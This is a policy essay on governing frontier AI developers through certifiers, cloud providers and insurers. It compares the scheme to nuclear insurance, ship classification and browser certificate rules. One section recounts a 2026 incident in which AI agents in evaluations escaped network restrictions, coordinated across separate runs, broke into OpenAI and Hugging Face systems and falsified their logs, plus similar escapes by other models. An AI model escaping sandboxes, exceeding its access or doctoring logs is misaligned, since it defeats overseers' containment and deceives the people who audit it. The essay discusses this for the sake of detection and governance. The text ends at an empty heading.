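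Investors could carry some of the risk instead of insurers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate fund and the developer pays them interest, but they lose their money if a defined AI catastrophe occurs. Regulators could make such a bond a condition of a licence. The money is set aside in advance, whereas an insurer promises to pay later. However, the bond pays only up to the amount raised, and its definition of a catastrophe might not cover what happens.

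### Lessons from nuclear power

Insurance for American nuclear power combines nearly all these ideas: compulsory cover, a mutual insurer, shared liability and a limit on what the industry pays. When the government began encouraging private reactors, electricity companies largely refused to build them without affordable insurance, and insurers would not offer enough cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act.

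The Act makes reactor owners responsible for all nuclear damage to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defences. Each site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, every large reactor in the country contributes, wherever the accident happened. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains the sums:

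- $500 million comes from the site's own insurance.
- Up to about $158 million comes from each of 95 reactors, making about $15 billion.
- A possible 5% surcharge on those contributions brings the total to about $16.3 billion.

Above that, the industry owes nothing, and Congress decides whether to provide more money. Reactor owners pay the $15 billion only after an accident, at no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting it all would take more than six years.

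The private insurance, sold by a pool called American Nuclear Insurers, is fairly cheap. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives an average premium of about $1.5 million per site for 2025, or 0.3% of the cover. A separate mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), provides the $1.06 billion that each site must have to stabilise and clean up its own reactor after an accident.

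The industry also has its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which it founded after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. American Nuclear Insurers inspects each site and adds surcharges for poor engineering. Trout cites evidence that these surcharges correlate with INPO's safety index and the government's own reports. This suggests that nuclear insurers can distinguish between safer and less safe customers, which cyber insurers mostly couldn't do. Accounts of the industry often say that INPO's ratings influence NEIL's premiums too, but the evidence Trout cites doesn't cover NEIL.

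Nuclear insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger well. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. The latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review found the insurers' figure closer to the historical record. At the insurers' rate, a fleet of 95 reactors would have a serious accident about every four years, yet the United States has had no comparable accident since Three Mile Island. Trout attributes this to plants becoming more than ten times safer, partly because of insurers, but government inspectors and INPO were also working on the same plants.

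The system has never faced a very large claim. Three Mile Island cost it about $71 million, well within the private insurance, and no accident since 1957 has drawn on the shared layer. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, in which three reactors released radiation, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. A similar accident in the United States would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion. Critics of the Act call the limit a subsidy, because owners don't have to insure against the most expensive accidents. Supporters reply that the Act gets victims money they might otherwise never receive.

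A similar pool for AI would have far fewer contributors. A modest charge on each of 95 reactors raises $15 billion. Five developers would each have to pledge $3 billion to match that, and $200 billion to cover a $1 trillion loss. The risk would also be less stable. Reactors change slowly, so an inspector's report remains useful for years, but a developer may replace its model before an insurer has finished studying it.

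Nuclear insurers also work alongside a powerful public regulator. A commercial reactor needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and must be insured to operate, so an owner that cannot get cover has to stop. A frontier developer needs no such licence, so it could keep operating even if an AI mutual inspected it as thoroughly as nuclear insurers inspect reactors and then refused to cover it.

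## How the three gates would work together, and where they collide

No equivalent of the nuclear licence ties an AI developer's certifiers, cloud providers and insurers together. Contracts, liability law or new statutes would have to link them, and proposals differ on how.

### Whose proposal each link comes from

Certificates and insurance are already linked on a small scale. AIUC insures only companies that hold a certificate under its own standard, AIUC-1. According to CSIS, outside evaluators check compliance every quarter. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) advises insurers across the industry to consider which standards a customer has passed, and suggests that reinsurers might press for some standards as a minimum condition of cover. Several of the paper's co-authors work for insurers and brokers, and would gain from a larger market.

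Ball proposed the link between certificates and liability protection. Ohio's House Bill 628, which was still in committee in August 2026, would protect companies nearly as much as his scheme. As CSIS describes the bill, a court would presume that a verified company was not liable for harm within the risk category the verifier had checked. A victim could defeat the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company had committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or concealed a serious risk it discovered later.

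The compute link comes from *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), which suggests that governments let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it submits to oversight. The company would notify the government before a frontier training run, and later perhaps submit a risk assessment and wait for approval. Auditors would inspect data centres, and regulators could eventually decide whether the finished model might be released. The state is the gatekeeper in this scheme, although outside firms could do the risk assessments. The scheme would also cover chips that a developer buys, which a cloud provider cannot control by refusing service. Heim and colleagues describe the private version, in which the provider checks for a licence or certificate and turns away customers without one.

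The link between insurance and compute is the weakest. Google Cloud has expanded its Risk Protection Program with new insurance partners and AI coverage, according to a reference in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). The programme helps ordinary business customers buy cover, but it does not require cover to rent chips.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a proposal for all three gates, but only in a single sentence. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a developer should have to accept outside supervision before investors will fund it, insurers will cover it or cloud companies will rent it chips. The supervisor would be an independent team inside each developer, paid from a common fund, with the power to halt large training runs, risky releases and agents operating outside a sandbox (a closed test environment). Insurers and cloud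 providers would help enforce that team's decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not say what happens if the insurer and the supervisor disagree, and they concede that private pressure would bind only willing developers. Three of the four researchers also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

These people do not share a plan. Ball considers compute governance unsuitable as a general way to govern AI within the United States, and says it would be senseless to try to deny compute to the domestic economy. A plan that combines his safe harbour with refusals by cloud providers would therefore rely on something he argued against.

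### One training run, from contract to release

A hypothetical developer wants to train a model on 50,000 rented chips. It pays $876 million in advance for a year's use, at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. The arrangement below is also hypothetical; it combines the proposals above and uses invented dates.

In January the developer has no model to test, so the certifier can judge only the company. The certifier asks how the developer will protect the weights, isolate dangerous tests and decide whether to halt a run. The insurer reads the audit, asks its own questions and offers a policy for the training period. The cloud provider verifies the developer's identity, checks the audit and the policy, and signs a contract that lets it suspend service if either lapses.

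Training starts in February. The provider checks whether the developer is using its chips as declared. The certifier returns halfway through, because the partly trained model may already have unexpected abilities. The insurer expects to hear about any serious change. From June the developer tests the finished model, sometimes with tools that could do damage if they reached the wrong computers. In August the certifier issues another certificate, this time for the model. The insurer extends its policy to cover public use, and the provider assigns chips to serve customers.

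A provider that asks only whether a customer is certified might accept the January certificate in August, and so help release a model that no outsider had examined. Under this timetable, the model would also be complete and running for two months before anyone decides whether it is safe to release.

| | Certifier | Cloud provider | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | A legislature, a standards body or the certifier | The provider, within any legal duty | The insurer, in its policy conditions |
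| What evidence does it see? | Internal records and the model, as far as the developer allows | Identity, payments, chip use and network traffic | Application forms, audit reports and past claims |
| What does it lose by wrongly approving? | Reputation, and perhaps its licence | Usually little | Claims, up to the policy limit |
| What does it lose by wrongly refusing? | The client's fees | Rent on the chips | A premium |
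| What can it refuse? | A certificate | Processing time | Cover |
| Who hears an appeal? | Often only the certifier | A court or arbitrator, if the contract gives grounds | A court over an unpaid claim, usually nobody over a refusal to insure |

The insurer pays for accidents but sees mainly documents, while the gatekeeper with the best view of the model does not pay for them. Each therefore has good reason to rely on another, and they can disagree even when neither has made a mistake.

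### The certifier approves and the insurer refuses

Suppose the January certificate arrives but every insurer declines to cover the developer. The cloud provider then has to judge why. The insurers may have learned something alarming about this developer, such as a series of concealed accidents, but they may equally be refusing to cover the whole industry.

Blanket refusals to cover AI are common. CSIS reports that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. One insurer's exclusion applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so it treats careful and careless customers alike. Trout and colleagues themselves advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that spread from a failure at a major model developer. Three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one fault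 could lead to claims from many customers, however good the developer's audit had been.

Under the cloud contract, the provider could ask insurers why they refused coverage. If an insurer lacked capital, the developer might offer a bond or set aside its own money instead. If the insurer objected to the developer's conduct, the provider would refuse too. But an insurer that wanted to avoid an argument would always cite capital, and the provider would soon stop hearing about conduct. The provider could instead accept an insurer's inspection report without requiring a policy. That would preserve the insurer's expertise, but the insurer would no longer lose money by being wrong, so the developer would in effect have hired another certifier.

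The amount of insurance a cloud provider requires matters as much as its reason for requiring it. Specialist AI policies stop at about $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS. Most serious developers could probably meet a $25 million requirement, but perhaps none could meet one of $2 billion. Whoever set the figure would therefore have more influence over who may train a model than any insurer assessing a particular developer.

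### A certificate ends during a prepaid contract

Now suppose the insurer agrees and training begins, but the certifier withdraws the developer's certificate five months into the contract. The chips cost about $73 million a month, so the developer has paid roughly $511 million for the seven months that remain.

If the provider keeps this money and rents the chips to someone else, it gets paid twice and profits when customers lose their certificates. If it has to refund everything, it loses money by enforcing the rule and may look for reasons not to. A more neutral contract would make the provider pass on whatever it earned by renting the chips again. If a new customer paid $400 million for the seven months, the original developer would get $400 million back and lose $111 million. The provider would keep $511 million whether or not the developer kept its certificate, so it would have no financial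 reason to prefer either outcome. But it would also have little reason to look hard for a new customer, so the contract might need to guarantee a minimum refund.

The certifier would still be under great pressure. Its signature would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a client that pays it far less, and if it withdrew certification by mistake, it could face a lawsuit it could not afford. Rosenbacke and colleagues list rules that would help. These cover what evidence a stop requires, how long it lasts and how quickly the developer can appeal, and they allow a short emergency stop that only an independent body may extend. The rules are meant for a supervisor inside the developer, but a cloud contract could adopt them.

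The contract also needs to distinguish between a developer that has failed and one whose certifier has failed. If the state revokes a certifier's licence, even its careful clients lose their certificates. Giving those clients sixty days to find a new certifier might be reasonable, but it would be very unwise to give a developer the same sixty days if its model had just escaped from a test.

A suspended developer could take a saved copy of the model to another provider, unless that provider also checks for withdrawn certificates. If the developer's insurance policy requires a valid certificate, the certifier's decision to withdraw it might also end the developer's cover that day, just after somebody had discovered a serious problem. People harmed by an accident the following week would then have no insurer to pay them. The policy should therefore continue for a fixed period after the certificate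 ends, although the insurer will charge for the extra risk.

### The insurer asks for confidential data

An insurer that receives only an annual audit may want to know what happens between audits. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers work with model developers to monitor their policyholders' AI use, and also discuss partnerships with cloud providers. But cloud providers usually promise to keep their customers' information confidential, and developers choose providers partly because of that promise.

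The developer can permit its cloud provider to share data with the insurer, and the insurer can refuse cover until the developer agrees. Google's programme lets customers produce a report on the security of their cloud settings and decide whether to send it to an insurer. Because a customer can withhold a bad report, a frontier developer could instead agree in advance to continuous reporting. But it could not consent on behalf of everyone who uses its models. A hospital's questions about patients, for example, should not reach a liability insurer.

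An insurer could learn much of what it needs from short answers to questions such as whether the developer used about as much compute as it declared, or whether machines reserved for dangerous tests were connected to the internet. Belfield describes a way for auditors to find undeclared work by sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip replies late, it may be busy with an undeclared job. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the content of the work. These checks would not show the insurer whether the model was dangerous, but they could reveal that the developer had broken a condition of the policy.

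For questions about the model itself, the certifier could read the confidential records and give the insurer its conclusion. Ball sees a similar use for private governance bodies, through which competing developers could share safety information without breaking antitrust law. Relying on the certifier is cheap and protects secrets, but it means the insurer depends on the same judgment it was supposed to check.

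### A safe harbour leaves less to insure

Suppose a developer can expect $100 million a year in claims over its customers' misuse of its models. Measures that halved misuse would save the developer and its insurer a combined $50 million a year. If a certificate fully protected the developer from misuse claims, the same measures would save them nothing. The insurer would then have no financial reason to ask how the developer screened its customers, and the certifier would be the only gatekeeper still checking.

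Ball can answer that insurers need limits on liability. In the 1980s, uncertainty about American liability law made insurance unaffordable or unavailable for makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment. A clear limit might make insurers willing to cover the claims that remained. His safe harbour also doesn't cover the developer's own use of a model, so an insurer would still care about how the developer ran its tests.

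The details could undo this. Ball suggests that protection might stop at incidents causing $500 million of property damage, and Trout expects insurers to stop selling catastrophe cover somewhere above that amount. The only misuse claims left to insure would then come from incidents too large for the available policies to cover in full.

Trout, by contrast, has proposed that liability for a narrow class of catastrophic accidents be strict, limited and exclusive to the developer. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, the developer would know the most it could owe, and nobody else would share the liability. This keeps insurance worth buying. But exclusive liability protects the cloud provider from lawsuits even when it serves an obviously reckless customer, so such a law would have to give the provider a separate duty to check its customers.

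California has avoided this collision by giving certificates so little legal weight that developers still need insurance. CSIS suggests that the state's insurance commissioner create demand for audits by encouraging insurers to lower premiums or restore cover for certified systems. Fathom, which developed the independent verification model, paid for the CSIS research. The more cautious *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) expects customers to prefer audited models once it is clear who bears the risk, but is unsure how much demand insurers, investors and business customers will create.

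### The arithmetic of layered checks

Three checks should be safer than one, but how much safer depends on whether the gatekeepers decide independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each would catch 60% of unsafe training runs and wrongly refuse 10% of safe ones.

In this example, each gatekeeper misses 40% of unsafe runs and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones. If a developer needs all three approvals and the gatekeepers judge independently, 6.4% of unsafe runs get through (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), because all three must miss the problem. But 27.1% of safe runs are blocked (1 − 0.9³), because one mistaken refusal is enough. If the cloud provider and insurer only check that a certificate exists, 40% of unsafe runs proceed, because only the certifier judges whether a run is safe.

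| Rule | Unsafe runs that proceed | Safe runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve, judging independently | 6.4% | 27.1% |
| Any two must approve, judging independently | 35.2% | 2.8% |
| The certifier decides and the others rely on it | 40% | 10% |
| Any one approval is enough | 78.4% | 0.1% |

Under the last rule, a developer needs only one approval. If the gatekeepers differ in strictness, the developer will learn which is the most lenient and apply there, so the strictness of the other two makes no difference.

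Requiring any two of the three approvals gives better results in both columns than relying on the certifier alone, but the rule would be hard to operate. An outvoted cloud provider would have to supply chips to a developer it had refused, and an outvoted insurer would have to risk its capital on one it distrusted.

The downside of requiring all three gates also depends on how many runs are unsafe. If 10 of 100 runs are unsafe, three independent gates would stop about nine of them, along with 24 of the 90 safe ones. The certifier alone would stop six unsafe runs and nine safe ones. The two extra gates would prevent about three more unsafe runs but also block 15 more safe ones. That trade-off is worthwhile if an unsafe run might cause a catastrophe, but not if it would merely produce an unreliable product.

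Even gatekeepers who never speak to one another can make the same mistakes. Suppose half of all unsafe runs have obvious faults, which each gatekeeper catches 90% of the time, and half have subtle ones, which each catches 30% of the time. Each gatekeeper still catches 60% overall, but 17.2% of unsafe runs now get past all three. That is nearly three times the earlier figure, because a fault that one gatekeeper misses is likely to be subtle, and the others are likely to miss it too. Different evidence would help more than another opinion on the same audit. For example, a cloud provider might notice a training run that the developer never mentioned to its certifier.

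CSIS responds to worries about weak certifiers by noting that an insurer who relies on one still risks its own money. Over many years and many claims, the insurer would have good reason to drop a certifier whose clients kept having accidents. But the market has few developers, and if catastrophes are very rare, the insurer might get that evidence too late.

### Certificates and insurance at sea

Shipping has relied on private certificates and insurance for much longer. Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and the American Bureau of Shipping, write technical rules for ships, inspect the ships and certify those that comply. Shipowners choose and pay their society. Mutual insurers called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs cover the owners' liability for spills, collisions and injuries, and generally require a ship to keep its classification. Lenders and cargo owners want evidence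 of both classification and insurance, and CSIS notes that nearly all major oil terminals require the insurance before a tanker can dock.

Ships have become much safer under this arrangement. The insurer Allianz counted 27 large ships lost in 2024, compared with more than 200 a year in the 1990s. Inspectors in European and North Atlantic ports detained ships after about 9.5% of inspections in 2000 and about 4% in 2024. Newer vessels, double hulls and better navigation must explain part of the improvement, and inspectors concentrate on ships they already suspect, so neither trend shows how much certificates and insurance contributed.

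Government port inspectors are also an important part of the arrangement. They board ships even when their papers are in order, and can hold a dangerous one in port. They also publish how often ships certified by each classification society fail inspection. Insurers can therefore compare the societies using evidence that shipowners did not pay for, but there is no comparable record for AI certifiers.

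Private approvals can still fail together. In December 1999 the tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The Italian classification society RINA had certified the ship after taking over its classification from another society the year before. A P&I club had insured it, and the oil company Total had chartered it after doing its own vetting. French courts convicted Total, RINA, and the ship's owner and manager, and the country's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

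Spain was less successful against the certifier of the *Prestige*, which sank in November 2002 after leaking oil along the Spanish coast. Spain sued the certifier, the American Bureau of Shipping, in New York and lost after almost a decade. It also pursued the ship's P&I club, whose policy covered up to $1 billion. The club relied on a clause under which it owed nothing until the shipowner had paid the victims, and the two sides were still in court more than 20 years after the accident. A cloud provider should check for such clauses before it accepts a policy as proof that a developer can pay for its accidents.

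Insurers can stop ships effectively. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off Iranian oil cargoes from P&I insurance. Tankers carrying Iranian crude could no longer unload at most terminals, so their owners stopped accepting it, and CSIS reports that Iran's oil exports plummeted. On 5 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, P&I insurers removed war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz. CSIS reports that the economic risk then became too high for shipowners, although missiles and mines were already strong reasons to stay away. The insurers were reacting to the war, not to faults in particular ships, so well-maintained tankers lost their cover along with neglected ones. A careful AI developer might lose its cover in the same way after another company's disaster.

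Some shipowners find other insurers and certifiers. Since Western countries restricted services for Russian oil in 2022, a fleet of mostly old tankers has carried it under frequently changing flags and with insurance that is hard to verify. Journalists and police in Norway uncovered a company that had issued false insurance papers to some of these ships. Others hold real certificates from a reputable Indian classification society, which took on dozens of Russian-linked tankers after Western societies dropped them. A cloud provider would therefore need to confirm a certificate or policy directly with the firm named on it, and decide in advance which firms it trusted.

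### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in is a harder test than any imagined run, because it happened before a release gate would operate. A UN-appointed scientific panel investigated it, and Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise the findings. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, and compromised parts of both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

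No American state scheme for certifiers was operating by then, so we can only ask what one might have done. The warning signs were visible for two months. A certifier visiting every twelve months would have had about a one-in-six chance of arriving in that time, and one visiting every six months would have had a one-in-three chance. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Weil identifies as the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, would have brought in a verifier every six months. If a certifier on that schedule recognised the signs 60% of the time when they were visible, its overall chance of catching the problem would have been only 20%. Even that may be too high, since OpenAI's own engineers saw some of the traffic and missed its meaning. The agents had also falsified their activity logs, so even an honest developer could have given false evidence to a certifier who relied on those logs.

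A cloud provider might have had better evidence, because its network equipment can record traffic separately from the customer's software logs. If a provider had run the machines and OpenAI had declared that the test area should have no outside connections, an unexpected connection could have raised an alarm in May. Without that declaration, the traffic might have looked like ordinary internet use. The provider could also have responded fastest, cutting the connection within minutes if its contract allowed this and someone there understood the alarm. Heim and colleagues say compute providers could disable systems whose activity is uncontrollable, such as a model behaving like a computer worm. A developer using its own data centre would have had no outside provider to step in.

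OpenAI's liability insurer would probably have learned least. Its most useful power was to require strict isolation of dangerous tests before it sold the policy. It could also have required prompt notice of any breach, but in May the engineers did not know they had anything serious to report. Any claim would have arrived after the damage had occurred. The insurer could then have raised the premium, refused to renew or contested the claim.

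A certificate required only for release would have come too late for all of them. Belfield's assessment before training would come early enough, if it covered how the developer planned to contain the tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and give their supervisor a veto over letting agents operate outside a sandbox, though these agents got out without anyone's permission. California may also move in this direction. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that an order the governor issued on 18 September brought some of the new laws' deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raises the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch." A verifier working inside the company in May might have asked about the strange traffic.

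Stricter release gates could make such accidents more likely, because developers and certifiers would run more dangerous tests to satisfy them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts. It eventually found four incidents in which its models had reached the internet from a test environment run by another company, then gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An insurer or cloud provider that requires such tests should also require proof that the test environment is properly isolated, including when the certifier runs it.

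## Whether the arrangement can govern without a final authority

Suppose a developer's new model passes its certifier's tests. The insurer reads the certifier's report, decides that the tests missed an easy way to make the model write malicious software, and cancels the developer's policy. The cloud provider's contract allows it to suspend an uninsured customer but doesn't require it to, and the provider would rather keep the revenue. Whether the model stays in use depends on whose judgment the three firms treat as final, and they may never have agreed whose that is.

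### The last word on rules, cases and force

A final authority can have the last word on rules, disputes or force. A legislature decides what the rules are, a supreme court decides how they apply to a disputed case, and a government with no armed rival can make people comply whether or not they agree. These powers don't always go together, though people may assume they do because modern states usually have all three.

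Medieval Iceland had a lawmaking assembly and courts but no king or police, so a man who won his case had to enforce the judgment himself with help from his friends. Companies that use international arbitration choose their own rules and judge, whose award is nearly always final. If the loser refuses to pay, the winner asks a national court to seize the loser's property.

Private gatekeepers over AI could also choose their rules and name an arbitrator, but they have much less control over force. A cloud provider can switch off its own machines, but it cannot enter a developer's data centre or recover a copied model. Only a state can lawfully do those things. It is less obvious whether the gatekeepers also need someone with final authority over rules and cases, and four well-known theories suggest different answers.

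### Ostrom on overlapping governments

In the 1950s many reformers wanted to merge the overlapping cities, counties and special districts of each large American urban area into one government. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called this single dominant centre "Gargantua" and argued that overlapping governments could work well, an alternative that became known as polycentric governance. A decade later, in *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom restated the definition of a polycentric system as one with many decision centres formally independent of one another.

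Their best evidence came from water management in southern California, where towns pumped from the same underground basins and each gained by taking more than the basin could sustain. The towns settled their claims in the state courts, whose decisions became much of the region's water policy. But lawsuits could not produce more water, so the towns also had to cooperate to import it. Los Angeles built the first large aqueduct alone, then required its neighbours to give up their independence and join the city if they wanted a share. They resisted so strongly that the next project, an aqueduct from the Colorado River, went ahead only through a new water district created by a coalition of cities.

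Ostrom and colleagues found that local governments cooperated most easily when costs and benefits were shared evenly, as when towns promised to help fight one another's fires. If one town paid and another benefited, someone usually needed the power to enforce the agreement. Informal negotiation also needed near-unanimity. Officials who feared that a higher government would step in often negotiated in secret and said little about their differences.

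Elinor Ostrom later studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that the ones that lasted had clear rules about who could use the resource, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and rose with repeated offences. Users helped write the rules and had a cheap way to settle disputes, and the government let them organise.

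This work predicts that the firms in the dispute over the model would strike a bargain. The developer might pay for another test, and the insurer might restore the policy with an extra condition. If one firm has to bear most of the cost, the bargain is likely to fail and the firms would go to court. So polycentric governance, as Ostrom and colleagues described it, does have a final authority for disputed cases, though most decisions are made without it.

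The water cases also suggest two risks. The three firms might settle quietly, so the public would never learn that an insurer had found a gap in the tests. And a provider with scarce chips could use them to make the others accept its terms, as Los Angeles did with its aqueduct. Elinor Ostrom's conditions also fit AI poorly because farmers who neglect a shared canal lose their own crops, whereas most people whom a dangerous model could harm have no part in running the arrangement.

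### Hadfield and Weingast on enforcement by refusal

The California towns could rely on courts whose orders sheriffs could enforce. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) asked whether a legal order could deter wrongdoing without a central enforcer. They built a mathematical model in which the only serious penalty is collective punishment, where many people independently refuse to deal with the wrongdoer. Their historical examples include medieval Iceland, the merchant guilds of medieval Europe and the mining camps of Gold Rush California.

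Such a boycott is hard to start because people disagree about what counts as wrong, and one person's refusal achieves little. Suppose a cloud provider would lose $50 million by refusing a reckless developer. If the other providers also refuse, the developer gives in, and the first provider avoids a scandal that would have cost it $80 million. If they don't, it has lost its $50 million for nothing. With a probability q that the others will refuse, refusing pays only if

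80q > 50, or q > 62.5%.

If each provider thinks there is a 50% chance that the others will refuse, none of them will, even if all of them privately believe the model is dangerous. If a body that they all recognise then publicly declares the developer in breach, each provider knows that the others have heard the verdict and expects them to act on it. If that raises their estimate to 90%, refusing still costs $50 million but is now worth an expected $72 million, so they all refuse.

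Hadfield and Weingast conclude that this kind of order needs a common institution to classify conduct as acceptable or not, but that it does not need its own police. Econlib says their view challenges the usual belief that law begins with government.

In the dispute over the model, the certifier has classified it as acceptable and the insurer as unacceptable. The theory predicts that the cloud provider will probably do nothing, because it cannot tell which verdict other firms will follow. The firms could fix this by agreeing beforehand whose verdict counts, but that would give someone the final say on cases. Hadfield and Weingast show how to do without a final authority on force, but the firms would still need one to decide cases.

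Hadfield has since proposed a public version for AI. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with a national registry, disclosing how much compute and data they used, which tests they ran and what risks they knew of. Businesses that bought access to a model would have to check that its registration was valid, as employers check a new worker's right to work. If the government suspended the registration, every business customer would have to stop using the model. She calls this an "off-switch." The state would decide whether a model's registration was valid and penalise buyers who ignored its decision, but thousands of buyers would do most of the enforcement. This would work even against a developer that owned its chips, as long as it wanted to sell access to its model.

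### Nozick and Cowen on rival protectors

Robert Nozick doubted that competing private authorities would remain separate. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined people without a government who pay agencies to protect them. When clients of two agencies quarrel, each agency sides with its own client. If the agencies fight and one usually wins, the loser's clients switch to the winner. If each is stronger near its own base, people end up under whichever agency is stronger where they live. If they are evenly matched, they agree to obey a common judge to avoid more expensive fights. In each case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system, though nobody planned it.

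AI gatekeepers don't compete in quite this way, because an insurer is not trying to replace a cloud provider. Nozick's argument applies better to firms that sell the same thing, such as certifiers. A certificate is much less useful if only one provider accepts it than if all do, so developers would probably converge on one or two certifiers. In the dispute between the three firms, Nozick would expect either a common tribunal or victory for whichever firm can act on its own. The cloud provider is that firm, because the insurer's refusal changes little while the provider keeps serving the model, and the certifier's approval is useless once the provider stops.

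Tyler Cowen was more worried about the common tribunal. In *Law as a Public Good* (1992), he argued that protection agencies can settle disputes peacefully only if they can punish a member that ignores a ruling, for example by refusing to cooperate with it. But they could use the same punishment against a newcomer that charged less, or a member that would not join in raising prices. Agencies able to keep the peace would therefore also be able to collude, and a sufficiently successful cartel would be hard to tell from a government.

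The economist David Friedman replied that agencies could make separate agreements with one another, so they would not need an industry-wide body. If there were many agencies, a cartel would be hard to organise. Bryan Caplan and Edward Stringham added that some kinds of cooperation are easier to sustain than others. A bank needs little persuading to let other banks' customers use its cash machines because it gains by doing so, whereas cartels tend to break down because each member gains by secretly charging less.

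Friedman's reply is weak for frontier compute, because only a few firms supply most of it. Caplan and Stringham's reply is stronger, because providers could agree on how to verify a certificate without being able to fix chip prices. But a tribunal that decides which certificates count has more power than a network of cash machines. It could settle the argument between the insurer and the certifier fairly and still refuse to recognise a new certifier whose stricter tests would embarrass the members' favourite customers. Cowen's theory predicts that this problem will get worse as the tribunal gets better at making its members comply.

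### Who rules web certificates

Website security provides a test of these theories. When someone visits a bank's website, the site presents a digital certificate from a company called a certificate authority, which has checked that the site's operator controls the web address. The browser accepts the certificate only if it can trace the certificate to an authority on a list of trusted ones. Google, Apple, Microsoft and the nonprofit-owned Mozilla maintain the most important lists. Outside auditors check the certificate authorities every year, and the authorities and browser makers write common rules in a voluntary body, the CA/Browser Forum. No treaty or statute establishes a worldwide hierarchy among all these organizations.

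Browser makers have the last word on the rules, as the aftermath of a 2019 vote showed. The Forum considered cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398, so that certificates with mistakes would expire sooner. Every browser maker that voted was in favour, but most of the certificate authorities were against, and the proposal failed. A few months later, Apple announced that its browser would reject new certificates lasting longer than 398 days. The authorities complied because websites need certificates that work on iPhones. Other browser makers adopted the limit too.

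Disputed cases have gone the same way. In January 2017 a researcher, Andrew Ayer, found certificates that Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued improperly. By March, Google's engineers had concluded that Symantec let partner companies issue certificates without proper supervision, and that at least 30,000 were in doubt. Symantec replied that only 127 were faulty. Annual audits had not prevented the improper issuance. After months of public argument, Google set a timetable under which Chrome rejected some of Symantec's certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million in cash and a stake in DigiCert. Mozilla followed a similar timetable, but delayed its last step because more than 1% of the million most popular websites had not yet replaced their certificates.

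Entrust had issued thousands of certificates with missing information and at first declined to cancel them by the deadline in the Forum's rules. Mozilla asked the company to explain this and a series of other failures. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates from November, and Mozilla and Apple later made similar decisions. Certificates already issued kept working until they expired, which gave customers time to move. Entrust sold its certificate business as well.

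Hadfield and Weingast's theory fits these cases well. Each browser maker refused separately, using shared rules and public evidence, and together they drove two large companies out of the market without any police. Nozick was partly right that authority would collect in one place, but several browser makers share it, and neither Google nor Apple has absorbed the others. The record supports Cowen less. Google has run its own certificate authority since 2017, so it had a motive to exclude competitors. Yet the browser makers accepted Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that began giving certificates away in 2015 and became the largest authority.

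In practice, browser makers have the last word on the web's certificate rules and on disputed cases, though each decides only for its own users. They don't have the last word on legal coercion, because a court can order a certificate issuer to break those rules. In July 2024 the issuer DigiCert discovered a mistake in its checks, and the Forum's rules gave it 24 hours to cancel about 83,000 certificates. One customer, the health-payments company Alegeus, obtained a temporary US court order forbidding DigiCert to cancel Alegeus's certificates. The court did not order browser makers to keep trusting DigiCert, so DigiCert could have lost its business for obeying the order.

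Other states have tried to overrule the browser makers directly. In 2019 Kazakhstan told internet users to install a government certificate that would let officials read their encrypted traffic. Apple, Google and Mozilla made their browsers reject it. The European Union, which has more influence over these companies, adopted a regulation in 2024 that requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from state-approved authorities. A browser maker may take precautions against a suspect certificate, but a public supervisor can investigate and ask the browser maker to end them.

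Cloud providers would find it much harder to copy this success. A website cannot choose its visitors' browsers, so it needs a certificate that all the main ones accept, and the strictest browser maker can set the standard. A developer chooses its cloud provider and may need only one, so the most lenient provider can set the standard. A cloud provider would also lose rent by refusing a developer, whereas browser makers lost none when they rejected Symantec and Entrust. Hadfield's registry would make AI more like the web by giving every business customer a duty to refuse unregistered models.

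### What the US government did to Anthropic

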